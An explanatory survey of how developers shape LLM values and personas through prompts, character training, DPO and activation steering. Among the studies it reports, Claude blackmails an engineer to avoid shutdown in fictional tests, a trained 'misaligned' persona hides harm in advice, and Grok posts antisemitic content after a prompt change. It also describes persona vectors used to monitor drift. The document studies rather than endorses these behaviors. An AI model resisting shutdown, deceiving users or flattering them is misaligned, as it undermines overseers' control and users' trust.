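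*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows how far expressed values can move in recent models. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, responded to scenarios in which two of Schwartz's values conflict, such as a government plan for total data surveillance to prevent terrorism. The models answered once without an assigned role, once as someone who favors the target value (a security official in the surveillance scenario), and once as someone on the other side (a civil-rights activist).

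GPT-4o scored how strongly each answer expressed the value. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the score was highest when the model played a supporter of the value, lower when it had no role, and lowest when it played an opponent. Supporter and opponent scores differed by an average of 2.46 points on a scale from 1 to 6.

Zhang and colleagues also told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as a person "strictly governed by a single supreme principle", and named one value as the principle. The named value ranked first in all 20 tests. Before this instruction, hedonism had ranked tenth and power ninth for GPT-5.2, while hedonism had ranked ninth and power tenth for Qwen3-Max.

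These results are strong evidence that prompts can control the direction in which current models' expressed values change. They are weaker evidence that prompts can control how much those values change, because telling a model to follow one supreme principle means telling it to express a value as strongly as possible, which few developers want. A model that can put security above everything else might still have trouble becoming slightly more cautious, and Chang and colleagues' results on rewriting suggest that small changes like this are harder to get.

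Models' value rankings also change when nobody asks them to favor a particular value. All ten models gave tradition more priority when responding to concrete conflicts than when answering Schwartz's questionnaire, and nine gave conformity less. When Zhang and colleagues then added time pressure and demanded an immediate choice, security rose and hedonism fell in all ten models. A developer who tests a model with a questionnaire before changing the prompt and with scenarios afterwards could mistake the effect of the new test for the effect of the prompt.

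Prompts had some limits. All ten models gave answers that were on balance neutral or favorable when asked to criticize self-direction or universalism. Their answers were slightly negative on average when they were asked to speak well of power. Being able to make a model argue as a power-seeker would therefore doesn't mean being able to make it endorse power.

### The case for prompts and its limits

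Developers have good reason to try prompts first. A new instruction needs only a sentence and takes effect in the next conversation, whereas fine-tuning required Arora and colleagues to train a separate version of each model for every value. Prompting also produced more of the target value than DPO did on their instruct models, and it was competitive with activation steering in Yang and colleagues' comparison.

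Prompts are also easy to inspect and undo. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found a new instruction in its published system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), an xAI executive said that an employee had made the change and that the company reverted it as soon as people pointed it out. Outsiders could hardly have found the same bias so quickly if it had been trained into the model's weights.

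Small differences in the wording of a system prompt may change its effect. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) asked models to label the values at stake in various scenarios, and varied the role the model was given, the definition of each value and the answer scale. On average, 85% to 92% of the answers matched the most common one. The role made little difference, but the definitions mattered more, and those written in terms of actions gave the most consistent labels. The experiment didn't test replies, but if the same holds for them, "acknowledge what the user hopes for before raising problems" would be a more dependable instruction than "be warm".

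A prompt can also be too weak when it goes against the model's training. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) gives the examples of telling a model to fail at math problems it can solve or to refuse to help. It proposes an adjustable setting that multiplies the prompt's influence while the model writes. This gives the developer finer control over how strongly the prompt acts, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities, so it is less simple than writing a prompt alone.

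Fine-tuning can reduce a model's ability to follow prompts that ask for particular values. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism against collectivism, using questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options. At first the models could follow a prompt for either side. As training went on, they increasingly chose the trained side even when the prompt explicitly asked for the other. The ability lasted longer in free-form answers but eventually declined there too.

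In most of the failures, the models also could no longer identify which option matched the requested view. Dierking and colleagues took the Llama models that had almost entirely lost the ability to do this or to follow the prompt, and briefly trained them to match options to views. Success at both tasks rose above 90% on new questions, and the models mostly kept their trained default. Commercial models go through much more varied training, so they may never lose these abilities to this extent. Still, developers who combine fine-tuning with prompts should check that the prompts work after training.

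System prompts also apply to every user, including those who want something else. For example, the personas that reduced accuracy in *Expert Personas* would not help someone with a factual question. An instruction to be warm could get in the way when the user with the café plan asks for blunt criticism. A prompt that gives users more influence over the tone has the opposite risk, as xAI discovered a few months after the episode in February.

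### Grok in July 2025

Grok replies publicly to posts on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it began posting antisemitic messages and praise for Adolf Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took the bot offline on X and later apologized.

xAI's statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes at length, traces the problem to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The update was live for 16 hours and added "a set of deprecated instructions" that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. One of them, as Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports, began "You tell it like it is". The Decoder's report on the apology describes the effect of an outdated instruction as making the bot mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones. xAI removed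 the code and published the new system prompt.

The posts, the shutdown and the company's statement are all on record, but the explanation of what caused the posts comes from xAI's own internal investigation, which leaves some uncertainty about which words were responsible. The slides for Han and colleagues' paper use Grok as an example of how prompting can go wrong, but they quote a different instruction, which told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". These accounts are compatible, since an instruction to be provocative, an instruction to match a post's tone and a general readiness to comply could all have contributed, but the public statements don't show how much each one mattered.

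xAI also said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. That is true in the sense that the company blamed the instructions and not a change in the weights. But instructions have an effect only through what a model has learned, and the same prompt can affect different models quite differently, as the study of smoking advice found. Another model might have reacted to the same lines with nothing worse than rudeness.

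xAI repaired the problem with another prompt change, and by July 15 it had revised the system prompt again. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI made the later revision because the new Grok 4, when asked for its view on a controversial topic, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions first.

If xAI's account is right, ordinary testing could easily have missed the July problem. An instruction to match a post's tone produces friendly replies to friendly posts, and the harm appears only when someone tries it on hostile ones.

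## Fine-tuning and character training

A system prompt works only in conversations that contain it, and a later message can lead the model to stop following it. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the new behavior should appear without an instruction. Developers who want a stable persona use fine-tuning to create it, which is called character training. Large companies keep most of their methods private. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the first open method, and its code, data and trained models are public.

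### Training a persona step by step

Maiya and colleagues took three small instruct models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, and trained a separate copy of each for each of 11 personas. Eight personas are mostly manners of speaking: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The other three concern values more directly. The loving persona is gentle and validates feelings, the flourishing persona tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first, and the misaligned persona hides harm in advice that looks helpful.

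The work begins with a constitution, here a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous constitution includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". The researchers wrote the statements by hand and revised the wording after testing early models.

The constitution then goes into the system prompt of a larger teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air. The teacher answers a set of messages in character, and the student model answers the same messages without the constitution. Some of the messages come from a general collection, and others are new ones meant to bring out the traits. For DPO, the teacher's answers are the preferred replies and the student's are the rejected ones. Because the training examples don't include the constitution, the student learns to write in character without being told to.

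In the last step, the student produces its own training data. Maiya and colleagues collected 1,000 answers to each of ten tasks, such as writing a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and 2,000 conversations between the student and a copy of itself. They used all 12,000 transcripts for SFT. The aim was to fill in details that the constitution leaves out, so the model also trains on claims about its character that no developer wrote. A nonchalant Llama, for example, wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

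Fine-tuning can change a model's manner without much changing the substance of its answers. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama replied that it couldn't help. The sarcastic version joked about the user becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, then suggested legal supplements. The poetic version recommended patience, comparing it to rivers carving stone.

### How well the personas held

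Maiya and colleagues looked at which traits the models chose to express instead of using questionnaires. They gave the model two one-word traits in a system prompt, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which it had chosen. An LLM judge then guessed the choice from the reply. They ranked about 150 traits by how often each was chosen across 25,000 replies, using the Elo rating system from chess.

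Before training, the three models' trait rankings agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.44. After training on the loving constitution, the average was 0.87, and the traits that rose and fell were mostly the ones a reader of the constitution would expect. This is good evidence that training moved the personas in the intended direction. It provides little information about how far they moved, because Elo scores are relative and the constitutions set no target levels.

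Maiya and colleagues next tested whether a persona survives attempts to break it. They added one of eight instructions to each of 500 messages, for instance to ignore any role-play and answer naturally. They then used a small classifier to predict from the reply which of the 11 personas the model had. Models that got their persona from a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Activation steering preserved the persona well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen, and character training preserved it best on average.

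Whether this robustness is desirable depends on who gives the instruction. One of the eight was "Please respond in a neutral, natural tone and style", which is a reasonable request from a user. A model that stays sarcastic after that request passes the test but fails to do what the user asked. Dierking and colleagues' fine-tuned models, which stopped following prompts for the opposite view, had a similar problem.

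In another test, which did not have this ambiguity, the original model answered a message, the user wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the second answer. The first two rows of the table give the classifier's accuracy on that second answer, where 1 is perfect. The other rows show how often an LLM judge found the fully trained model's replies more coherent than the alternative.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
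|---|---|---|---|
| Persona recognized, DPO only (F1) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Persona recognized, full training (F1) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than activation steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| More coherent than DPO only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The coherence figures probably overstate the advantage of character training. The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, which also wrote the preferred replies, so it may favor text that resembles its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges risks bias and circularity. They also tuned the steering strength by hand, to 0.7 for Llama and 525 for Gemma, and better tuning might have improved the steered replies. On Gemma, a system prompt nearly tied with character training.

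They report that character training didn't reduce general ability, except for the misaligned persona, whose constitution encourages misleading answers. Their scores suggest another exception. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to 47.4 with the loving persona and to 47.9 with the flourishing one. Gemma's scores rose slightly with both personas, so the drop doesn't seem to be a general effect of the method, though it is still awkward for a persona that is supposed to tell hard truths.

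### Sorting existing preference data by value

Arora and colleagues instead used preference pairs from four public collections, always treating the reply that expressed the target value as the preferred one. They made a subset for each of 15 values: creativity, curiosity, deception, discretion, empathy, engagement, fairness, honesty, humor, justice, legality, open-mindedness, personalization, privacy and violence. The subsets ranged from 637 pairs for violence to 66,509 for empathy.

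The labels were more reliable for some values than for others. Three people checked 100 preferred replies per value, and at least one of them saw the target value in 77% of replies on average, but in 99% for violence and only 38% for empathy. Arora and colleagues think people expect some empathy from any chatbot and notice it only when there is a lot.

They trained the eight models from their prompting test with DPO on each subset, then gave them the same political writing requests, which ranged from an essay to a bad rap. The table shows the average share of replies that expressed the target value with the prompt alone (from the earlier test), with DPO alone, and with both.

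| Model | Prompt only | DPO only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 1.2% | 8.8% | 27.4% |
| OLMo-2 13B, base | 1.6% | 5.4% | 18.7% |
| Mistral-nemo 12B, base | 1.9% | 10.5% | 26.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after SFT | 33.8% | 4.1% | 38.2% |
| OLMo-2 13B, after SFT | 25.5% | 4.1% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| OLMo-2 13B, instruct | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |
| Mistral-nemo 12B, instruct | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

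Instruct models expressed the target value in about 2.8% of replies before any change, and DPO alone raised that by less than two percentage points. When the two were combined, the prompt produced nearly all of the increase, and training added 3 to 6 points.

In base models, by contrast, training did more than prompting, and the two together did far more than the sum of their separate effects. This is probably because DPO on conversations also taught these models to respond to instructions. Formatting may account for some of the gap, because the base models received the prompt in a chat format only after training.

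The results behind these averages differ widely between values, and the amount of training data doesn't explain the differences. With both methods, justice appeared in about half of the replies after training on 3,590 pairs, while curiosity appeared in 14% after training on 15,758. Models probably mention justice when discussing political topics, whatever their training. When Arora and colleagues tried to make the SFT and instruct models deceptive, the models expressed transparency and accountability most.

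Several side effects appeared along with the target values:

- Related values became common. Creativity brought innovation with it, empathy brought understanding, and justice brought fairness.
- Every value, including the ones that have nothing to do with warmth, made the models more empathetic and more validating in a test of human-like language. Open-mindedness had the largest effect on empathy. Models trained for humor sometimes claimed to have a physical body.
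- Most of the positive values, such as honesty, empathy and legality, made models refuse harmful requests more often. Creativity made them refuse less often, and its effect was larger than that of violence or deception.
- Scores in general knowledge and mathematics hardly moved. TruthfulQA varied more, with average changes from −5.6 for the Llama base model to +4.2 for the instruct version.

Arora and colleagues measured the language and refusal effects by comparing models that had both the training and the prompt with models that had neither. DPO alone did little to the target values in instruct models, so much of the extra validation in those models may come from the prompt. These results don't show that fine-tuning for honesty will by itself make an assistant more flattering.

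### Why DPO did so little in one study and so much in the other

The self-written data in character training can't be the main reason. After the DPO step alone, the classifier already recognized the personas quite well.

The strength setting is another candidate. For a message $x$ with a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$, DPO minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

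Here $\pi$ is a reply's probability under the model in training, $\pi_0$ is its probability under the original model, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The bracket measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. It starts at zero, and training pushes it up less strongly as $\beta$ times the bracket grows. For $\sigma$ to reach 0.9, the bracket must reach about 22 if $\beta$ is 0.1 and about 220 if $\beta$ is 0.01. A smaller $\beta$ therefore allows training to change the model more.

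Arora and colleagues' results fit this. With prompting and training combined, the target value appeared in an average of 40% of replies at $\beta = 0.01$, 21% at 0.1, and 18% at 0.9. The table above shows higher levels, averaging 34% at 0.1, so the trend is more dependable than the exact figures. When $\beta$ fell from 0.1 to 0.01, open-mindedness rose from 17% to 55%, empathy barely changed, and deception fell.

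But $\beta$ doesn't explain the difference between the studies, because both used 0.1 for their main results. Maiya and colleagues did train more forcefully in other ways. They used adapters of rank 64 instead of 4, a much higher learning rate, and an extra term that directly rewards making the preferred reply more likely. The DPO formula without this term depends only on the relative likelihood of the two replies.

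The data probably matter more. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured whether models of 3 to 8 billion parameters supported, opposed or stayed neutral on topics such as immigration. DPO on two standard preference collections hardly changed these stances. Most pairs in those collections differed in style and length but took nearly the same position. The researchers then had a larger model write new pairs in which one reply supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO on these pairs raised a small Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.02 on one of the standard collections.

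The algorithm mattered too. On the same new pairs, two other preference-training methods raised support by 0.15 and by nothing. DPO also worked better in one direction than in the other. When the preferred replies opposed immigration, which the model had seldom done before, it moved only part of the way. (Bhatia and colleagues also report that a smaller $\beta$ kept their models closer to the original, the opposite of Arora and colleagues' finding, so a developer should test this setting and not rely on a rule.)

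Arora and colleagues had already chosen pairs that differed in the target value, so a lack of contrast explains only part of their result. A second weakness of borrowed pairs is that even the preferred reply can reflect the target value less than what the model would write by itself. In *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026), researchers trained a version of Olmo 3 7B on pairs in which the preferred reply was the safer one, and the model became less safe. The preferred replies were much less safe than the model's own would have been.

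Something similar may have happened with empathy and honesty. The reply labeled more honest in a pair could still be less honest than a modern instruct model's usual answer. If so, training on it teaches the model nothing useful. A base model has more to learn from such a pair, which is consistent with DPO's larger effect on base models. In character training, the rejected reply comes from the model being trained, so every pair favors the intended behavior over the model's current behavior.

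The two studies also measured different things. Arora and colleagues' labeling model described values in its own words, so a reply labeled "compassion" presumably didn't count as empathy. The persona classifier had to choose one of 11 options, so a faint trace of sarcasm could be enough to identify the sarcastic persona. A sarcastic voice can also appear in a reply on any subject, while a value such as privacy is hard to work into a rap about fascism. Some of the apparent advantage of character training would likely disappear if both methods were tested the same way.

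### Predicting a change from the training data

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tries to predict how a dataset will change a model's values before the model is trained on it. The researchers first ranked 265 values in Olmo 3 7B at each stage of its training, using 43,960 questions that each involve a choice between two values. Values related to safety, such as age-appropriateness, rose during SFT and fell again during DPO. The final reinforcement learning stage changed little.

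This differs from Bhatia and colleagues' finding that standard preference training leaves values roughly where SFT put them. Both find that SFT has a large effect, and Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) supports this. It found that the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, after only SFT, behaved much like the finished products on a range of safety tests. SFT can also set values that nobody chose. Bhatia and colleagues trained the same base models on two datasets meant to teach general instruction-following. One made the models mostly neutral on political topics, and the other made them more supportive of whatever the topic was.

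To predict a change, the researchers behind *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* compared activations. For each DPO pair they subtracted the activations of the rejected reply from those of the preferred one, which gives a direction $d_i$. They derived another direction, $r_v$, for each value $v$ from example replies. The predicted change is the average overlap between the two:

$$\hat{\Delta}_v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i \cdot r_v$$

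For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they used the difference between the example reply and the model's own reply to the same message. They also tried comparing the texts with a separate embedding model, which represents a text's meaning as numbers and doesn't require access to the model being trained.

Most of the predictions were better than chance. Activations worked better for DPO and text embeddings for SFT. On a dataset of faulty code, which lowered some values related to safety, activations predicted the change moderately well and text embeddings failed, presumably because nothing in the wording of a coding request suggests a change in values. A 1% sample of the data gave much the same predictions as the full set.

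The researchers call their results "somewhat inconclusive", with good reason. Many of the values in the test rise and fall with the model's general tendency to refuse, so a method that only detects whether refusals will increase could appear to predict dozens of values. They wrote a second test without refusals, and the values still moved together, though less. The method also only ranks the changes, without estimating their size. A developer might learn from it that warmth will gain more than rigor, but not whether warmth will rise by the intended amount, or at all.

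Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) reports that filtering out training examples with an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. If a trait can persist after the examples that show it are removed, then reading the training data is an unreliable way to predict what the model will learn.

### What developers publish

Anthropic described its early character training method in June 2024. Willison (2024) quotes that account and notes that the model in effect trains itself. Claude writes messages relevant to a trait, answers them in character and ranks its answers, and Anthropic uses the rankings to train it further. Maiya and colleagues use a variation on this idea.

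Since then, the companies have published more about the character they want than about how they train it. In January 2026, Anthropic released the constitution by Askell and Carlsmith for anyone to use without permission. Lambert, who also worked on *Open Character Training*, described Anthropic's shorter 2023 constitution as an input to training, not a description of the model's final behavior. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, likewise states that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect" it.

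In 2026 OpenAI also reported how often its models complied with the Model Spec, including its guidance on personality and tone. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These are overall figures, so they don't show how closely the models match the intended personality.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of training from a large developer. The researchers wanted to stop Claude from taking harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. That goal differs from making a model warmer, but their work shows how much the results of training depend on the content of the example replies.

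They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted a similar temptation, but the rate of harmful actions fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to think carefully and be open about uncertainty, and deleted those instructions before training. The assistant explained its ethical reasons more often in these transcripts, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. Maiya and colleagues had also prompted a model to play a character, then removed the prompt before training.

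In a third dataset, which was quite unlike the tests, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. It worked as well as the best earlier dataset with about 1/28 as much text. Nearly all of its effect depended on having Claude rewrite each reply to fit the constitution better. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, which together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. The evidence comes from Anthropic's own models and tests, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why some of the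 methods work.

Character training can also spread an unintended habit. The Deep Feed (2026), summarizing an account by OpenAI, reports that mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's replies rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI traced much of the later increase to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose prompt encouraged playful language. This personality handled 2.5% of the traffic on GPT-5.4 but produced 66.7% of the goblin mentions, making them roughly 80 times as common in its replies as in others. The habit also spread to replies without the personality, because the data for supervised fine-tuning included some of the output that mentioned goblins. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026. It had begun training GPT-5.5 by then, so it told its coding tool, Codex, in the prompt not to mention goblins.

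## Activation steering

A developer who finds a fine-tuned change too strong has to train the model again or counteract the change with a prompt, as OpenAI did with Codex and the goblins. With activation steering, a developer can raise, lower or switch off the change from one reply to the next. Steering requires access to the model's internal activations, which most model providers don't offer their customers.

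### How a steering vector works

The usual way to build a steering vector is the one Han and colleagues used: average the activations at layer $\ell$ over replies that express a trait, and subtract the average over replies that don't, so that $v_\ell = \bar{h}_\ell^{+} - \bar{h}_\ell^{-}$. As the model writes a new reply, a program multiplies the vector by a strength $\alpha$ and adds it to the activation $h_\ell$ at that layer:

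$$h_\ell' = h_\ell + \alpha\, v_\ell$$

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose the average activation is (2, 5, 1) for warm replies and (1, 3, 1) for neutral ones. The steering vector is the difference between them, (1, 2, 0). The model is answering the user who has the café plan, and its current activation is (1.5, 3, 4).

| Strength | Activation after steering |
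|---|---|
| −1 | (0.5, 1, 4) |
| 0 | (1.5, 3, 4) |
| 1 | (2.5, 5, 4) |
| 3 | (4.5, 9, 4) |

A positive strength moves the activation toward the warm replies, and a negative one moves it away. The third number stays at 4 because the two sets of examples didn't differ in it. If the warm examples had also been more flattering than the neutral ones, adding the vector would increase both warmth and flattery.

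At a strength of 3, the second number is 9, nearly double the average for warm replies. Later layers have rarely processed values this large, and the text can become repetitive or lose coherence. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried strengths from 1 to 20 on Llama 3.1 8B. Most traits peaked at a low or moderate strength and then weakened, while coherence and relevance kept falling as the strength increased.

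Steering strengths are hard to compare between models because activations differ in size, which may be part of the reason Maiya and colleagues needed such different settings for Llama and Gemma. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, set the strength as a fraction of the typical length of an activation at that layer. In the example, the vector has a length of 2.24 and the activation 5.22, so a strength of 1 is a shift of 43%. This makes settings easier to compare, but developers still have to measure replies to learn how much warmth a given shift adds, as Jin and colleagues did in their calibration. They also have to choose the layer by trial. For personas, researchers usually pick one in the middle or later part of the model.

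### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues (2025) automated the collection of the two sets of replies with persona vectors, which need only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) reused the procedure and describe its steps in *Steer Like the LLM*. A program generates five instructions that encourage the trait, five that encourage its opposite, and 40 questions, half of which it keeps for testing. The model answers each of the other 20 questions ten times under every instruction, which gives 1,000 replies on each side. An LLM judge scores the replies, and the program discards those that are incoherent or didn't follow their instruction. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets of remaining replies.

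Han and colleagues found that vectors computed from prompted replies can also make a model more compliant in general. Persona vectors are computed from prompted replies too, but the effect should be smaller for them because the replies on both sides of the subtraction follow an instruction, so some of the compliance should cancel out.

Steering directions appear early in training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for traits such as sycophancy and rudeness at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, and found usable ones after 0.22% of pretraining. These early vectors still steered the finished instruct model, although they pointed in quite a different direction from the vectors at the end of pretraining (a cosine similarity of about 0.3). A vector that steers toward a trait may therefore not be the only one that does, or the best one.

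Steering adds little to some traits that a model already expresses strongly. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, extracted vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b and had a judge score each trait from 0 to 100. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it, and steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10. Empathy and epistemic humility, which is close to candor in Anthropic's sense, were natural in both models. Hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy gained the most.

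Their set of 17 traits for talking with patients shows the same division. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results marked ten of the traits as undesirable, including premature reassurance and overstepping personal boundaries, and all ten were steerable. A developer who steers for warmth may therefore get little additional empathy and a lot of premature reassurance. The scores exaggerate the contrast somewhat, since a trait that starts near 100 can't rise much. Also, gpt-oss-20b judged its own replies as well as Qwen's.

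Steering two traits at once can also fail. Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits on Qwen3-8B, adding both vectors at the highest strength. In some pairs of steerable traits, both vectors lost much of their effect. This never happened when at least one trait was natural.

### Monitoring and screening with the same vectors

A persona vector can also serve as a measuring instrument. The projection of an activation onto the vector shows how far it lies in the direction of the trait:

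$$p = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

In the example with three numbers, the unsteered activation has a projection of 3.35. The neutral replies average 3.13 and the warm ones 5.37, so the model is about to write something fairly neutral. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) proposes using projections this way during real conversations to detect when a model drifts from its usual persona. It also limits drift by capping activations along one direction, but leaves the use of such caps in commercial products as an open problem.

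Projections can identify training examples that would teach an unwanted trait. *Concept Influence* (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on datasets that make models misbehave broadly. Using projections to choose which examples to remove reduced sycophancy more than using influence functions, an older technique that estimates how much each example contributed to a behavior. The best method for Qwen on two of the datasets compared each example with the model's own reply to the same message. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* uses the same comparison to predict the effects of SFT.

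Screening data with persona vectors covers only the traits someone thought to include, so a dataset with an unforeseen fault could pass every check. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight persona vectors in Qwen3.6-27B to compare two ways of teaching a model the same seven false facts. Only the sycophancy vector separated the two sets of texts on every fact, and it was the hardest of the eight to interpret as a sign of the misbehavior that followed.

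Chen and Arditi have recommended another use, preventative steering, in which developers add the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training is less likely to build it into the weights. Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested this in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) on three models while fine-tuning them on data that taught hallucination or sycophancy. As steering strength increased, general knowledge scores moved by at most 2.1 points, but refusals changed much more. At the highest strength of hallucination steering, the success rate of harmful requests on one test fell from 61% to 22% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 91% to 6% on Qwen2.5-14B, even though hallucination stayed at 70% or above.

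That side effect is welcome, though some of it was probably just the return of refusals that the hallucination data had eroded. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and their direction varied between safety tests. On Llama, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one test, while compliance with unsafe requests fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

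### Why the same vector fails on some inputs

When Braun and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-Chat, 29% to 43% of answers moved the wrong way, depending on how they wrote the training prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tries to explain these failures by the geometry of the training examples.

Each training example pairs two copies of the same question, one with the answer that matches the behavior and one with the answer that doesn't. Subtracting one copy's activation from the other's gives a difference vector, and the steering vector is the average of these differences over all pairs. Suppose one behavior has the difference vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), and another has (1, 3) and (1, −3). All four are equally long, but the first two average to (3, 0), which is close to both, and the other two average to (1, 0), which is close to neither.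 The second steering vector is short because the large components canceled out, and it adds the same (1, 0) to inputs that needed quite different changes.

Braun found this pattern across 36 behaviors. The typical arrow was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviors and more than four times as long for the least steerable. When the arrows pointed in more similar directions, steering had a larger average effect and moved fewer answers the wrong way. The arrows' lengths varied by a similar amount for all behaviors, and this variation didn't explain the failures.

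A second predictor is how well the vector separates the two kinds of examples. Braun projected all the activations onto it and calculated

$$d' = \frac{\lvert m^+ - m^- \rvert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_+^2 + s_-^2\right)}}$$

where $m^+$ and $m^-$ are the average projections of the matching and non-matching examples, and $s_+$ and $s_-$ are their standard deviations. The warm and neutral averages in the earlier example are 2.24 apart. If the standard deviation within each group were 0.5, $d'$ would be 4.5 and the groups would hardly overlap. With a standard deviation of 2 it would be 1.1, and many neutral replies would already lie further along the vector than many warm ones. Behaviors with a high $d'$ were easier to steer. For the six most steerable behaviors, 9.5% to 22.5% of answers moved the wrong way, compared with about half for the six least steerable.

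A developer can calculate both measures before steering anything, but they seem more useful for comparing behaviors than for comparing ways of building a vector. Adding explicit instructions to the training prompts made the arrows point in much more similar directions, but the resulting vectors didn't steer any better. Vectors from the seven kinds of prompt pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviors. There was much less overlap in which individual questions they moved in the intended direction. From correlational evidence, Braun concludes that some behaviors don't correspond to a single direction, so no fixed vector would fit them.

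Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.05) across 50 behaviors between the separation of positive and negative examples and how strongly the steered replies expressed the trait. This doesn't directly conflict with Braun's result, because Bas and Novak didn't divide the separation by the variation within each group, and they scored the trait in free-form replies rather than measuring the change in preference between two answers. But users see free-form replies, so Braun's measures need testing on such replies before anyone relies on those measures to choose a vector for warmth.

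### Steering compared with prompting

Bas and Novak also compared steering with a simple prompt that told the same model who it was. They tested behaviors ranging from personality traits to impersonations of famous scientists, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 to 100.

| Type of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as agreeableness | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception and sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
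| Stock characters, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

These results suggest that steering can shift how a model talks but can't supply knowledge, such as the facts of Curie's life. The first row is the most relevant here because warmth and caution are closer to personality traits than to impersonations. Steering is slightly ahead in that row.

Steered replies were much less relevant and coherent than prompted ones. Average relevance was 44.0 with steering and 78.6 or higher with prompting, and average coherence was 49.3 compared with about 88. These averages cover all five types of behavior and may include steering strengths well above the best one, in which case a carefully chosen strength would do less damage. The trait scores may also overstate how well steering works, since Bas and Novak warn that a judge can prefer an exaggerated version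 of a trait to a realistic one. For example, a reply to the café question that offers only encouragement and doesn't mention the café could still score highly for agreeableness.

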